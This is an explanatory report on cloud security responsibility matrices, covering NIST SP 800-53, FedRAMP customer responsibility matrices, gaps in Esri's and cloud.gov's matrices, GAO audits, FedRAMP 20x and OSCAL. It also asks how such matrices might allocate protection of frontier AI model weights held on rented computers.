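# Responsibility matrices in cloud security rules, and whether they could allocate the protection of frontier model weights

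## What a security responsibility matrix is

A security responsibility matrix is a table that lists security measures and the party that must carry out each one. Cloud computing made such tables common because neither the company selling a cloud service (the provider) nor the organisation using it (the customer) runs the whole system. The provider owns the buildings, the machines and some of the software. The customer brings its own data and staff, and usually some software. An attacker can get in through either party's part of the system. The matrix records who is responsible for each measure so that none is missed because each party assumed the other would handle it.

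Governments, payment-card companies, auditors and industry bodies all include some version of the security responsibility matrix in their rules. Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, now face the same problem of dividing security responsibilities, since many of them train and run those models on computers that somebody else operates.

### Controls, catalogues and baselines

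The unit of the table is the control, a single stated security measure such as limiting who may enter a server room. US government rules take their controls from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, a numbered catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must use the catalogue and other organisations may, each picking the controls it needs. The controls fall into 20 families, each with a two-letter code: AC for access control, PE for physical and environmental protection, SI for system and information integrity, and so on. The Cloud Controls Matrix, a rival catalogue that an industry body writes for cloud services alone, has 207 controls in its current version, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026).

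Control SI-2, Flaw Remediation, for example, begins "Identify, report, and correct system flaws". A later clause covers patching, the installing of corrected software after someone finds a flaw. It requires the organisation to "Install security-relevant software and firmware updates within" a certain time of their release, which the organisation sets for itself. NIST warns that an organisation relying on somebody else's control cannot assume it is good enough just because the control number is the same. A provider that gives itself ninety days to install updates and a customer that has promised its regulator fourteen can both truthfully claim to have SI-2.

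SI-2 lists actions without stating who must take them. Before 2020, NIST's control statements named either the organisation or the information system as the one that had to act. NIST removed the name in Revision 5 of the catalogue because it wanted controls to describe outcomes. It also cautions that a control's wording does not settle whether a system's owner carries it out alone, relies on someone else for it, or does part of it. The catalogue therefore describes what has to happen, and a responsibility matrix records who does it.

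Few systems need every control, so most organisations start from a baseline, which NIST describes as a predefined set of controls that meets the needs of a particular group. They then tailor it by adding or dropping controls and filling in any values left blank. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has three main baselines of increasing strictness: Class B, Class C and Class D. In FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, all three include SI-2. Only C and D include automated checks that updates have been installed, and only D includes a separate access check at the equipment itself, in addition to the one at the building's entrance. Release 5.2.0 of the catalogue dealt mainly with software updates and patches, but NIST (2025) did not change its own baselines.

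### How the owner changes with the service

Cloud providers sell three broad kinds of service, and the contents of the matrix depend largely on which kind the customer buys. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) gives the usual definitions. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) provides raw computing power, storage and networks, on which the customer installs whatever software it likes. Platform as a service (PaaS) provides a managed environment for running the customer's own applications. Software as a service (SaaS) provides a finished application, such as web-based email, and the customer controls little beyond a few settings.

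SI-2 is worded the same way for all three service models, but who patches the operating system, the software that runs a computer and supports its other programs, depends on the model. Under IaaS, the customer controls the operating system and patches it. Under PaaS, the provider patches it. Under SaaS, the provider patches both the operating system and the application.

Even IaaS is less simple than that, because a rented machine usually involves two operating systems. The provider runs a host operating system on the physical computer, with a virtualisation layer that divides it into virtual machines, each with its own guest operating system. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, publishes a *Shared Responsibility Model* that covers this division. For the virtual-machine service EC2, it assigns the host system and the virtualisation layer to AWS and the guest system to the customer. For the storage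 service S3, AWS runs every operating system, and the customer manages only its data, its encryption options and the permissions it grants.

A company can buy both of those services on the same day, so it needs an allocation for each service rather than one for the whole provider. No single document covers every provider, service and control, as the auditor David Skrdla remarked in *Implementing the Shared Security Responsibility Model in the Cloud* (2024), a Cloud Security Alliance panel discussion. However, Microsoft lists four duties that its customers keep whichever services they buy: data, accounts, access management, and endpoints, meaning the laptops and other devices people connect from.

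### A specimen matrix

An invented specimen for a customer that rents virtual machines, following AWS's division of labour, could look like this:

| Control | Entry | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| Keep each customer's virtual machines separate from other customers' | Provider | The provider runs the virtualisation layer; the customer has no part in it |
| Set the firewall rules for each virtual machine | Customer | The provider supplies the firewall; the customer decides what traffic to let through |
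| Install operating-system updates (SI-2) | Shared | The provider patches the host system; the customer patches the guest system |
| Control who enters the data centre (PE-3) | Inherited | The provider guards the building; the customer counts that control towards its own obligations |

The provider does all the work in both the "provider" and "inherited" rows, but the customer's duties differ. A customer that must itself comply with SP 800-53 has to show its assessor a physical access control, even if it has no building to guard. It meets this duty by inheritance, which means relying on a control that another, already assessed system carries out. The customer has no duty to separate different customers' virtual machines, so that control belongs in the "provider" row.

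### Two meanings of "shared"

The entry "Shared" causes trouble. AWS uses it for controls that apply to both parties "in completely separate contexts or perspectives". For example, AWS patches its infrastructure and trains its employees, while the customer patches its guest systems and trains its own employees. Neither has to wait for the other. Each of these controls is two tasks, and a matrix with finer rows could give each task a single owner.

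But people also use the word for one task that needs both parties. Suppose the provider prepares a corrected operating system and the customer has to restart its machines before the correction takes effect. If the customer never restarts them, the flaw stays open, even though the provider has recorded the update as released and the customer has recorded patching as the provider's job. Splitting the row in two helps only if somebody also writes down who tells whom, and by when.

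The Cloud Security Alliance labels the two cases "shared (independent)" and "shared (dependent)". A control's label can change with the service. The Alliance's data protection guidance marks data classification, the sorting of data by type and sensitivity, as independent for IaaS but dependent for PaaS and SaaS. John Oseh, a security consultant on the Alliance's 2024 panel, said that the point where responsibility passes from one party to the other can be a grey area, especially when several vendors are involved in the same control. NIST similarly writes that what it calls hybrid controls, in which the customer inherits one part and carries out the other, add risk when it is unclear who implements and maintains each part.

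Even with two labels to choose from, an entry can be mislabelled. Morozumi (2024), in *Question of CCC-03 in the CCM V4 Implementation Guidelines*, pointed out to the Alliance that one entry was marked only "Shared" and asked whether it should be "Shared (Independent)". The programme manager agreed and said a correction was already planned. The error was small, but even Morozumi, a director of the Alliance's Japan chapter, had to ask about it.

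### What makes an allocation binding

A security responsibility matrix is not binding on its own. The instrument that contains it determines what force it has and who can act on a breach. Four types of instrument are in common use.

A certification is a decision by a public authority or an approved assessor that a service meets a published standard. Whoever granted the certificate can suspend or withdraw it. A customer harmed by a lapse can complain or move its business, but the certificate alone does not normally give it a legal claim against the provider.

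An attestation report is even less binding. It is an independent auditor's written opinion on a company's description of its own controls, and nobody can enforce it. The auditor can list the controls that failed or decline to give a clean opinion. Readers may then press the provider to fix the problems, or may not read far enough to find them.

The parties themselves can enforce a contract term. If either the provider or the customer neglects its controls, the other can claim damages or end the agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementing CCM* (2025) requires the provider and customer to put the minimum terms in the contract; an informal understanding from the sales process is not enough. The value of these remedies depends on the rest of the contract, since providers commonly cap their liability. In most legal systems, outsiders cannot enforce the contract, even when a failure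 harms them.

A licence condition is a precaution that a government requires in return for permitting something, such as the export of advanced chips. If the licence holder breaks the condition, the government can revoke the licence and often fine or prosecute the holder. The condition binds only the holder, so a holder that depends on other companies has to pass the duty on to them by contract.

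The instruments can also be combined. If a contract requires the provider to keep a certificate, losing it is a breach, which gives the customer a remedy that the certificate alone does not.

### Model weights on other companies' computers

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training is very expensive, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the monitoring and usage limits that the developer, the company that trained it, applies to its own service. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A bank can cancel a stolen card number, but a developer cannot disable stolen weights by changing its own copy, and the thief can make more copies. Developers nonetheless often keep their weights on machines they do not own, because training a frontier model and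 running it for millions of users takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are usually faster to rent than to build. Some developers also sell access to their models through cloud companies' platforms. The host, the company that operates the computers, then controls the building, the hardware and often the software layer underneath the developer's own.

The general models of shared responsibility are a poor fit for a developer that keeps its model weights on rented machines. Microsoft's passage on AI is written for organisations that use an AI service. Under it, Microsoft secures the infrastructure and the hosting of the model, while the customer protects its sensitive data and guards against malicious prompts. A developer's weights are presumably "data", which Microsoft makes the customer's responsibility in every kind of service, but the host is responsible for securing many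 of the ways to reach them, from the data-centre door to the virtualisation layer. If a thief used the stolen model to attack third parties, the victims would not be party to the contract between developer and host. A matrix also does not specify how strong each measure has to be. The research organisation RAND has a separate scale for that, SL1 to SL5.

### Five questions for any scheme

Two schemes can produce similar tables but work very differently in practice. Five questions reveal most of the difference.

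1. Who writes the allocation? A provider knows its own system best, and it also has a reason to leave the awkward tasks to the customer. A regulator has less of that motive and less of the knowledge.
2. How fine is it? A single row for "patching" hides the split between host and guest systems. Finer rows leave fewer gaps, but they take longer to write and go out of date sooner.
3. Does it allow sharing? A scheme may accept the bare word "shared", may require a description of each party's part, or may insist on one owner per row.
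4. Who checks? It could be the provider itself, an auditor whom the provider pays, a government assessor or the customer. It also matters whether anyone checks the customer's half, because an auditor who examines only the provider will not see it.
5. What follows a failure? The provider may lose a certificate, get a bad report, owe damages or pay a fine, and sometimes nothing happens. For most breaches a late penalty can at least pay for repairs. With stolen weights it cannot bring the copy back, so a penalty is useful only if the prospect of it made the parties more careful beforehand.

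## FedRAMP's customer responsibility matrix

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets US agencies reuse a single assessment of a cloud service instead of each examining it from scratch. The Office of Management and Budget set it up in 2011, Congress wrote it into law in 2022, and the General Services Administration (GSA) runs it. Providers are assessed against a baseline of SP 800-53 controls, but the assessment covers only the provider's own work. The provider therefore has to give agencies a customer responsibility matrix that lists what remains for them to do.

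### Impact levels and classes

The baseline depends on how much damage a failure could do. Under a federal standard called FIPS 199, an agency rates its information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A rating is low if a loss would do limited harm, moderate if the harm would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic. The highest rating sets the level for the whole system. A public map of fire hydrants needs no confidentiality, but it could count as moderate if altering it could send a fire engine to the wrong street.

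Until 2026 FedRAMP named its baselines Low, Moderate and High after these ratings. Low is now Class B, Moderate is Class C and High is Class D, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Class A is a new, transitional class that a provider can enter with a recent report from certain other schemes. Agencies should not use a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is working towards a higher class.

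The Class D list in FedRAMP's (2026) certification rules has 409 entries, counting each enhancement (a numbered addition to a control) separately. Knox Systems, a compliance vendor, gives 322 for Class C, and the old Low baseline had 156. The figures 410 for High and 323 for Moderate still appear in many documents because the older lists also included CA-5, which requires a plan for fixing known weaknesses. The Defense Department adds its own requirements for military data, and US export rules have used the High baseline as a condition for hosting advanced chips abroad.

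### Who assesses and who authorises

The provider hires an outside firm to test its service. FedRAMP long called these firms third-party assessment organisations, or 3PAOs, and now calls them independent assessors. For Classes B to D, FedRAMP must recognise the firm, and the firm must have finished its assessment within the three months before the provider applies. The provider stays accountable for everything in the application, whoever wrote it. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply on a provider's behalf, but stopped because this caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents (FedRAMP, 2026).

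If the application succeeds, FedRAMP certifies the service, but certification alone does not allow an agency to use it. The agency's authorising official, a senior executive, must also accept the risk by signing an Authorization to Operate for the agency's own system, including the cloud service it relies on. FedRAMP used to call its own decision an "authorization" too, and renamed it "certification" to end the confusion. On the older route to certification, one agency sponsors the provider and signs its own authorisation before FedRAMP certifies the service, while the newer "program" route requires no sponsor.

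### The security plan and its seven labels

The provider's main document has traditionally been a system security plan, which describes how the service meets each control. Appendix A of the plan takes the controls one at a time, and for each the provider ticks a box for its "control origination", meaning where the control comes from. In its template for the High baseline, FedRAMP (2023) offers seven choices:

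| Label | Who does the work | FedRAMP's example |
|---|---|---|
| Service provider corporate | The provider, through a company-wide system | The corporate network's address look-up service |
| Service provider system specific | The provider, for this service only | Intrusion detection that exists only on this platform |
| Service provider hybrid | The provider, in both ways | Scans of the corporate network, plus scans of this service's databases |
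| Configured by customer | The customer, by changing a setting | Entering the range of network addresses the customer uses |
| Provided by customer | The customer, by adding hardware or software | The customer's own single sign-on system |
| Shared | Both | Security training |
| Inherited | Another provider that already has FedRAMP approval | A SaaS provider relying on an IaaS provider's building security |

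The three "service provider" labels divide work that the provider does anyway, so they matter more to the assessor than to the agency. "Configured by customer" and "provided by customer" are more useful to an agency than a single "customer" label would be, because an agency can change a setting in an afternoon but may need a year to buy a product. The "shared" label is weak because FedRAMP has no separate label for a single task that needs both parties. In FedRAMP's example of a shared control, the provider and the customer each train their own staff, which the Cloud Security Alliance would label "shared (independent)". For every shared control, FedRAMP requires the provider to describe its own functions and the customer's.

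Under the template's instructions, the assessor tests only the provider's part of a shared control, so a clean report doesn't cover the agency's part. The agency must carry out, document and test everything that falls to the customer, and the provider has no duty to get the agency's part tested.

Appendix J of the plan is a workbook with two main parts. The Control Implementation Summary summarizes the plan in a short entry for each control, giving its status and origination. The customer responsibility matrix, written for the customer, shows whether the customer can inherit each control and describes what the customer must do.

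In response, the agency writes its own security plan. GSA runs cloud.gov, a PaaS for other agencies, and *Cloud.gov FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process*, the customer guide, starts with a request for the provider's package, which contains the provider's security plan, both parts of the workbook, the assessor's report and the list of open weaknesses. For an inherited control, the agency can point to cloud.gov. For a shared or customer-owned control, it must describe its own part and supply evidence. The authorising official then decides whether to sign.

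### Full, partial and stacked inheritance

The cloud.gov matrix has three possible answers to whether a customer can inherit a control: yes, partial and no. "Yes" means the customer has nothing to add. Password strength, for example, is "partial" because cloud.gov's login service enforces the rule but the customer still has duties for its own accounts.

FedRAMP requires the assessor to confirm that customers can inherit any control the provider marks as fully inheritable. If customers can inherit a control only when they use the service in a certain way, the provider must describe that use, and the assessor checks that too. Nobody can fully inherit the first control in each family (AC-1, PE-1 and so on), because it requires written policies and every organisation needs its own. Organisations can inherit controls only from a service that FedRAMP has approved. If a provider relies on an unapproved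 company, the provider is fully responsible for the control, even though the other company does the work.

Inheritance gets more complicated when one cloud product is built on another. Suppose an agency buys a SaaS product whose maker rents machines from an approved IaaS provider. The SaaS company is then both a customer and a provider. It must answer every row in the IaaS provider's matrix, either by doing the task itself or by passing it on, and it must write its own matrix for the agency. The SaaS company relies on the IaaS provider's approval, which FedRAMP calls a leveraged authorisation.

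The SaaS company's plan should show this chain, but two instructions in the template are hard to reconcile. One requires the SaaS company to name the other provider and state what functionality it inherits. Under the other, the description "must simply say 'Inherited'", and FedRAMP's reviewers judge whether the set of controls is appropriate. A company that follows only the second instruction gives the agency little idea of what the underlying provider does.

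An AI developer selling a model to agencies as SaaS on a rented, FedRAMP-approved cloud would be in the same middle position. An outside assessor would test the developer's half as well as the host's, which is an advantage over the ordinary case of provider and agency. The assessment would probably still miss a good deal, because FedRAMP assesses a particular cloud service offered to government, and the developer may keep other copies of the weights on research or training machines outside that offering.

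### Counting the rows in Esri's matrix

Esri publishes the matrix for ArcGIS Online, its web service for making and sharing maps, which it offers to agencies at the Moderate level. Version 3.8 has 67 rows but covers only 38 controls and enhancements, because Esri often gives each lettered part of a control its own row.

In 4 of the 67 rows, the customer can fully inherit the control, so the provider is responsible for it. These rows include keeping the login notice on screen until the user accepts it and backing up system documentation. Each of the other 63 rows describes something the customer must do. It is hard to tell how many of those are shared, because Esri has no column for shared controls and only sometimes mentions its own part. Identity and login account for 24 rows, mostly because the customer has to connect its own login system to the service. Another 11 rows concern training,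 and 9 of them repeat the same sentence.

The Moderate baseline had 323 controls, so 285 of them do not appear. An agency can presumably inherit most of those. But Esri lists four inheritable rows, so a missing row could mean either that Esri handles the control entirely or that somebody left out a customer task.

Physical access control, PE-3, is an easy case. In SP 800-53 it has seven parts:

- checking people's authorisation at the entrance and controlling who goes in and out
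- logging entries
- controlling the public areas
- escorting visitors
- securing the keys
- counting the keys from time to time
- changing locks and combinations when a key goes missing or an employee leaves

Esri's matrix lists no physical controls, and an agency using a website has no part in any of these tasks at the data centre. If a SaaS company rents its machines, the IaaS provider does all seven parts. The SaaS company inherits them from the provider, and the agency inherits them from the SaaS company. The agency still has to guard its own offices, but that belongs in its own plan rather than in Esri's matrix.

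Account management, AC-2, goes much less smoothly. In FedRAMP's current text it has twelve parts, (a) to (l), and Esri has no row for it, although only the customer can know who works there and who has left. Some of the duties turn up under other controls. Esri's AC-3 row makes the customer responsible for managing access and roles, which roughly covers deciding what types of account to allow, who may have them and with what privileges (parts a, c, d and i). The first IA-5 row covers setting up users, which is most of part (f). None of the rows covers:

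- appointing account managers (b)
- approving requests for new accounts (e)
- monitoring how people use accounts (g)
- telling account managers when somebody leaves or changes job (h)
- reviewing accounts at set intervals (j)
- changing shared passwords when a member of the group leaves (k)
- tying all of this to the agency's procedures for departing staff (l)

An agency still has these duties under SP 800-53, and the Control Implementation Summary in the same workbook may mark AC-2 as shared. But an official who used the matrix as a checklist could easily miss these duties.

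IA-5, which governs passwords and other login credentials, does have a row for each part from (a) to (i), and the customer has a task in all nine. From part (f) onwards, however, Esri's rows follow the lettering of Revision 4 of SP 800-53, the edition before the current one. Part (i) in Revision 5 requires changing the credentials of group accounts when membership changes, but Esri's part (i) covers general safeguards, as in Revision 4. Neither control therefore has a row for changing a shared password when an employee who knows it leaves.

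GSA has had to correct its own matrix too. In *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021), the cloud.gov team changed the inheritance entries for nine controls. Three changed to "no", including inactivity logout and penetration testing, which had both been listed as "partial" without qualification. Four changed to "partial" and two to "yes", one of which concerns internet telephony, a feature cloud.gov does not support. The errors corrected to "no" were the risky ones, since they could have led customers to rely on cloud.gov for work that nobody was doing.

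Cloud.gov's pages differ on how many controls are left to the customer. The cloud.gov guide puts the controls that agencies can "inherit or share" at about 60 percent of 323, which would leave some 130 for the customer alone. *Cloud.gov Compliance & Controls*, another page for customers, has agencies "inheriting over 60%" and does not mention sharing. An older page, *FedRAMP Tracker*, describes most of the controls that cloud.gov does not fully cover as shared and only a limited number as fully the customer's. An agency planning its staffing would get quite different answers depending on which page it read, and would have to open the workbook to see how the controls are divided.

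### Whether agencies do their share

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has examined the customer's side several times. For *Cybersecurity* (2026), GAO checked three practices on two cloud systems at each of four agencies, the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, and the Small Business Administration. Only three of the eight systems, both of Transportation's and one of State's, fully met all three practices.

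Agencies fully met the continuous monitoring standard for three systems and partly met it for the other five, and the results for incident response were the same. Service level agreements, the contract terms that set measurable performance targets and penalties for the provider, were complete for five systems, incomplete for one and missing for two.

The failings were fairly basic. Veterans Affairs had written procedures for audit logs but could not show that it collected or reviewed the logs from its providers. The Small Business Administration had an unsigned security plan for one system and could not produce a vulnerability scan for either. The State Department could not show that it had reviewed the provider's security reports for one system, and said the responsible teams had moved in a reorganisation.

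GAO did not claim that the four agencies it chose represent the rest. It graded agencies on what they could document, so it may have missed work for which they kept no evidence. It did not check the matrix row by row, and its results do not give the number of customer controls that were actually missing. Still, each agency must test its own share of the controls, so if it has no evidence, nobody else is likely to have any.

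GAO's *Cloud Security* (2023) reported similar results at four other agencies (Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and Treasury), none of which had fully implemented every practice the auditors checked. FedTech, a trade magazine, reported that the agencies fully met FedRAMP requirements for only four of the 15 systems. According to SecurityWeek, Treasury still needed to define security responsibilities for some of its SaaS systems, which is the purpose of a responsibility matrix. GAO made 35 recommendations, nine of which remained open in April 2026.

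Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each agency, have found the same problems. In March 2026 their joint council drew on 35 reports, issued by 19 of their offices and GAO between 2014 and 2024, to compile best practices for cloud security, including continuous monitoring and oversight of providers. Agencies are not solely to blame, since an earlier GAO review found that FedRAMP's guidance on requirements and responsibilities "was not always clear".

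Providers face heavier penalties than agencies. FedRAMP requires providers to keep a working inbox for security messages, and Coalfire, a security firm, lists the penalties for those that do not: public notice from March 2026, removal from FedRAMP's marketplace from May, and removal plus a three-month ban from July. An agency that neglects its own responsibilities gets a recommendation from an auditor. Its authorising official could withdraw the authorisation, but would be reversing their own decision.

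### What FedRAMP 20x and the 2026 rules change

GSA announced a new route to certification, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), applications for Classes B and C opened in August 2026, but the pilot for Class D had not yet begun. The older route, known as Rev5 after the current revision of SP 800-53, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 cover both routes and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, with later dates for some documents.

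Under 20x, a provider shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, each of which states a result, instead of describing its controls one by one. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), that the provider persistently reviews the effectiveness of its security training, corresponds to more than ten SP 800-53 controls. Providers must back each indicator with automated checks, at least two in Class C and four in Class D. FedRAMP recommends at least one for Class B but does not require it.

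FedRAMP is also phasing out the long security plan. Providers on either route will instead keep a Security Decision Record, in both human-readable form and JSON, a common data format. Agencies' tools must also handle OSCAL, a format designed for security controls. For each Rev5 control, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) asks for "short and simple high-level summaries" of the control's status, the mechanisms behind it and the checks on it, including any inheritance from another cloud service. A provider that already holds a Rev5 certification can wait to switch until its first independent assessment after 1 August 2027, so the old plans will be in use for some time.

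The future of the customer responsibility matrix is less clear. FedRAMP's *Certification Package Overview* (2026) replaces the main body of the Rev5 plan "not including appendices", and the matrix is in an appendix. But the matrix is not among FedRAMP's minimum contents for a certification package, which are the overview, the decision record and a sample of the provider's regular reports. The required summaries cover what the provider inherits from others, but not the tasks it leaves to its customers. The matrix will probably survive for Rev5 services and may well disappear for some 20x services.

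Every customer does get a secure configuration guide. FedRAMP's *Secure Configuration Guide* (2026) requires the provider to explain how to access, configure, operate and eventually shut down the most powerful administrator accounts, and how the settings that only those accounts can change affect security. FedRAMP also recommends that providers publish the guide, ship their services with secure defaults and let customers compare their current settings with the recommended ones. Agencies must review the guide and configure the relevant settings.

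For settings, this is probably better than a matrix. Esri's instruction to manage roles according to policy does not specify which settings an administrator should choose, but a comparison tool could. However, 20 of the 63 customer rows in Esri's matrix concern staff training, handling leaked information and the agency's own authorisation, which no configuration guide would cover. The part of AC-2 about departing staff also depends mostly on the personnel office telling the administrator in time.

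The information should at least be more current. Providers on the 20x route must update their packages at least monthly in Class B, every two weeks in Class C and weekly in Class D. Rev5 providers have up to a year between updates, or six months in Class D, and FedRAMP calls the one-year limit "the absolutely poorest worst case for horrible customer experience".

Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules on agency use, an agency that finds the new package insufficient cannot require extra material from a certified service unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The agency may still ask the provider to clarify what it has already supplied.

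## OSCAL: responsibility in machine-readable form

An agency that buys ArcGIS Online has two documents about the same duties, Esri's responsibility matrix and the agency's own security plan. To find out whether the plan covers the matrix, an official has to search the plan for a passage that deals with each of the 63 customer rows. The two documents have little in common except control numbers, and even those are misleading where Esri follows the lettering of an older edition. A language model could propose matches, but somebody would have to check them before the agency signed. The official has to repeat the comparison whenever Esri revises the matrix.

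Federal security plans have had this kind of trouble for decades. When NIST reviewed agencies' plans in 1990, it could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP recalled that warning in an early 2026 proposal and judged that its own plans had barely improved on a 1998 template. One person still writes the answers by hand for another to read.

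NIST and FedRAMP began work on the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) in 2016 to change this. OSCAL is a set of file formats. An OSCAL file can be in XML, JSON or YAML, three common notations for structured data, and any program built for the format can read it.

### Seven kinds of file

OSCAL has three layers. The control layer covers what a system must do, the implementation layer covers how the system does it, and the assessment layer covers what an assessor found.

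| File | Layer | Contents | Usual author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Control | A full list of controls, such as SP 800-53 | NIST or another standards body |
| Profile | Control | A selection from a catalogue, such as a FedRAMP baseline | The programme that sets the baseline |
| Component definition | Implementation | How one product can help meet certain controls, whoever installs it | The product's maker |
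| System security plan | Implementation | How one system meets each control in its profile | The provider or the customer |
| Assessment plan | Assessment | What the assessor will test, and how | The assessor |
| Assessment results | Assessment | What the tests showed | The assessor |
| Plan of action and milestones | Assessment | Known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them | The system's owner |

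The files refer to one another. A system security plan names its profile, and the profile draws on a catalogue, so a program can list any baseline control the plan leaves out. FedRAMP has dropped the last file in the table. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, providers will keep a list of accepted weaknesses instead, because most of these plans were used to tolerate weaknesses for a long time.

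OSCAL can also be used for non-federal systems. *Continuous Proactive Security with OSCAL* (Iorga, 2025), a set of slides by the head of NIST's OSCAL work, includes the Cloud Controls Matrix, the payment-card standard PCI DSS, SOC 2 audits and DORA (the EU's rules for banks and insurers) among the frameworks OSCAL can express. Thoughtworks' *Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL)* (2025) adds the Singaporean and Australian governments' catalogues. A catalogue only lists controls, though, and the allocation of responsibility for them goes in the system security plan.

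### How a plan records who does what

FedRAMP's *Developer Data Bytes* (2023) explains that when one system relies on another's approval, the underlying system hands some responsibility to its customers, and the customers inherit some controls from it. OSCAL has a separate entry for each side of both transfers, four in all.

For example, part (f) of AC-2 requires an organisation to create, change, disable and remove accounts. In a web application, the provider runs the login software, but only the agency knows who has left. The provider's plan might record this split of responsibility as follows. The contents are invented, but the field names come from NIST's *System Security Plan Model v1.2.3 JSON Format Outline*.

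```json
{
  "control-id": "ac-2",
  "statements": [{
    "statement-id": "ac-2_smt.f",
    "by-components": [{
      "component-uuid": "LOGIN-SERVICE",
      "description": "The login service manages all accounts.",
      "export": {
        "provided": [{
          "uuid": "P1",
          "description": "Disabled accounts stop working within a minute."
        }],
        "responsibilities": [{
          "uuid": "R1",
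          "provided-uuid": "P1",
          "description": "Disable the account of anyone who leaves."
        }]
      }
    }]
  }]
}
```

Real identifiers are 36 characters long, and the format requires a few more of them than this fragment has. The fields work as follows:

- `control-id` and `statement-id` give the control and the lettered part of it, here AC-2 and (f).
- `by-components` splits the answer among the parts of the system that help to meet the control, and `component-uuid` identifies the part, here the login service. A duty that belongs to no particular product can go under a component that stands for the whole system, as in the worked example in NIST's *OSCAL Leveraged Authorizations*.
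- `export` holds what the provider passes on to customers.
- `provided` lists what customers may inherit, and `responsibilities` lists what they must do themselves.
- `uuid` is the identifier of a single entry. The `provided-uuid` inside the responsibility ties the duty to the service it goes with.

The agency's own plan has the matching half, also under part (f) of AC-2:

```json
"inherited": [{
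  "uuid": "C1",
  "provided-uuid": "P1",
  "description": "The provider's login service blocks disabled accounts."
}],
"satisfied": [{
  "uuid": "C2",
  "responsibility-uuid": "R1",
  "description": "An administrator disables leavers' accounts the same day."
}]
```

The agency uses `inherited` to claim the benefit of P1 and `satisfied` to describe how it carries out R1. Elsewhere in the plan, the `leveraged-authorizations` list gives each provider approval the agency relies on, with its date.

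These entries avoid much of the ambiguity of the word "shared". If a task needs both parties, the provider can link the duty to the service, as in the fragment. If both parties do the same kind of work separately, such as training their own staff, the provider exports a duty with no link. A control the customer can inherit in full has a `provided` entry and no duty. Any entry can also name the responsible role and the people or organisations in it, but the format does not require this.

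A SaaS company on a rented cloud can use all four entries in one plan. It inherits from the IaaS provider, meets the duties that provider left to it, and exports its own list to the agency. This is much more informative than the single word "Inherited" in FedRAMP's old template.

### Checking for gaps

With both files, finding the missed duties is a subtraction:

1. Collect the `uuid` of every entry under `responsibilities` in the provider's plan.
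2. Collect every `responsibility-uuid` under `satisfied` in the customer's plan.
3. Remove the second list from the first. Whatever remains is a duty that the provider left to the customer and that no customer entry answers.

Suppose a provider exports one duty for each of the twelve parts of AC-2, and the agency's plan addresses only the five that Esri's matrix roughly covers under other controls. The program prints the other seven, including the duty to change shared passwords when somebody leaves. A careful official could find the same seven by hand, but the program can repeat the check whenever either file changes. It can detect these changes easily because anyone who edits an OSCAL file must give the whole document a new identifier.

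The same method also catches the reverse problem, where the agency's plan points to a `provided` entry that the provider's plan does not contain, so the agency is relying on something the provider does not offer. When cloud.gov changed three controls to "no" in 2021, this check would have flagged every customer plan that still relied on the old entries. NIST's *OSCAL Implementation Layer* formally requires an inherited item to match exactly one `provided` entry. The accompanying list of rules has no equivalent for `responsibility-uuid`, so an agency that wants the gap check has to write it or buy it.

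The check covers only what the provider chose to export. Esri's matrix leaves out seven parts of AC-2, and the check would find no gap for any of them in an OSCAL file with the same omissions. A program could also list every control part for which the provider exported nothing, and the agency could ask the provider about them. But `export` is optional, so the provider's file would be valid even with those omissions.

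The pointers are also optional. A `satisfied` entry without its pointer causes a false alarm, because the duty looks unanswered. Omitting the pointer from an `inherited` entry is worse, because no program can then test the claim.

The customer also has to be able to read the provider's file, but providers have reason to keep security plans confidential, since a detailed plan would help an attacker. NIST's slides on leveraged authorisations describe three situations. If the customer can read the provider's plan in OSCAL, it needs no separate matrix. If the customer cannot read the plan, as is usual in FedRAMP, the provider gives it a matrix in OSCAL. If the provider's plan is still in an old format, the customer gets an old-style matrix and has to check it by hand.

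Even a full set of matching entries does not show that the controls work. The customer writes the `satisfied` entry itself, in free text, and the entry can be wrong or out of date. The written audit-log procedures at Veterans Affairs, for example, would have made an acceptable entry, though the department could not show GAO that it followed them. In its new decision record, FedRAMP asks separately for verification that each control's measure is appropriate and validation that it is in place and working as intended, with independent versions of both. OSCAL's assessment files can store the results of such tests, but somebody has to carry them out.

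A match also does not show that a control is strict enough, although OSCAL can help here. A plan can record the value each party has set for a control, under `set-parameters`, so a program could detect that the provider allows itself ninety days to install updates while the customer has promised fourteen. This has mattered more since 2026, when FedRAMP stopped setting most of these values. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) explains that the minimum had become a ceiling, which almost no provider tried to exceed. Each provider now sets its own values, and customers will have to compare them.

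### Official backing, few users

The Office of Management and Budget wrote OSCAL into a government-wide memorandum, M-24-15, in July 2024. Under the deadlines in FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation*, GSA had until 25 January 2026 to start receiving FedRAMP documents in machine-readable form, "to the extent possible". Agencies had until 25 July 2026 to ensure their compliance tools could read and write OSCAL or a successor that FedRAMP named, but neither deadline required cloud providers to produce anything.

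The Department of Veterans Affairs announced that it was the first agency to submit an OSCAL security plan to GSA, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. MeriTalk gave July 2026 as the deadline for submitting such plans, but in the memorandum that deadline is for the tools.

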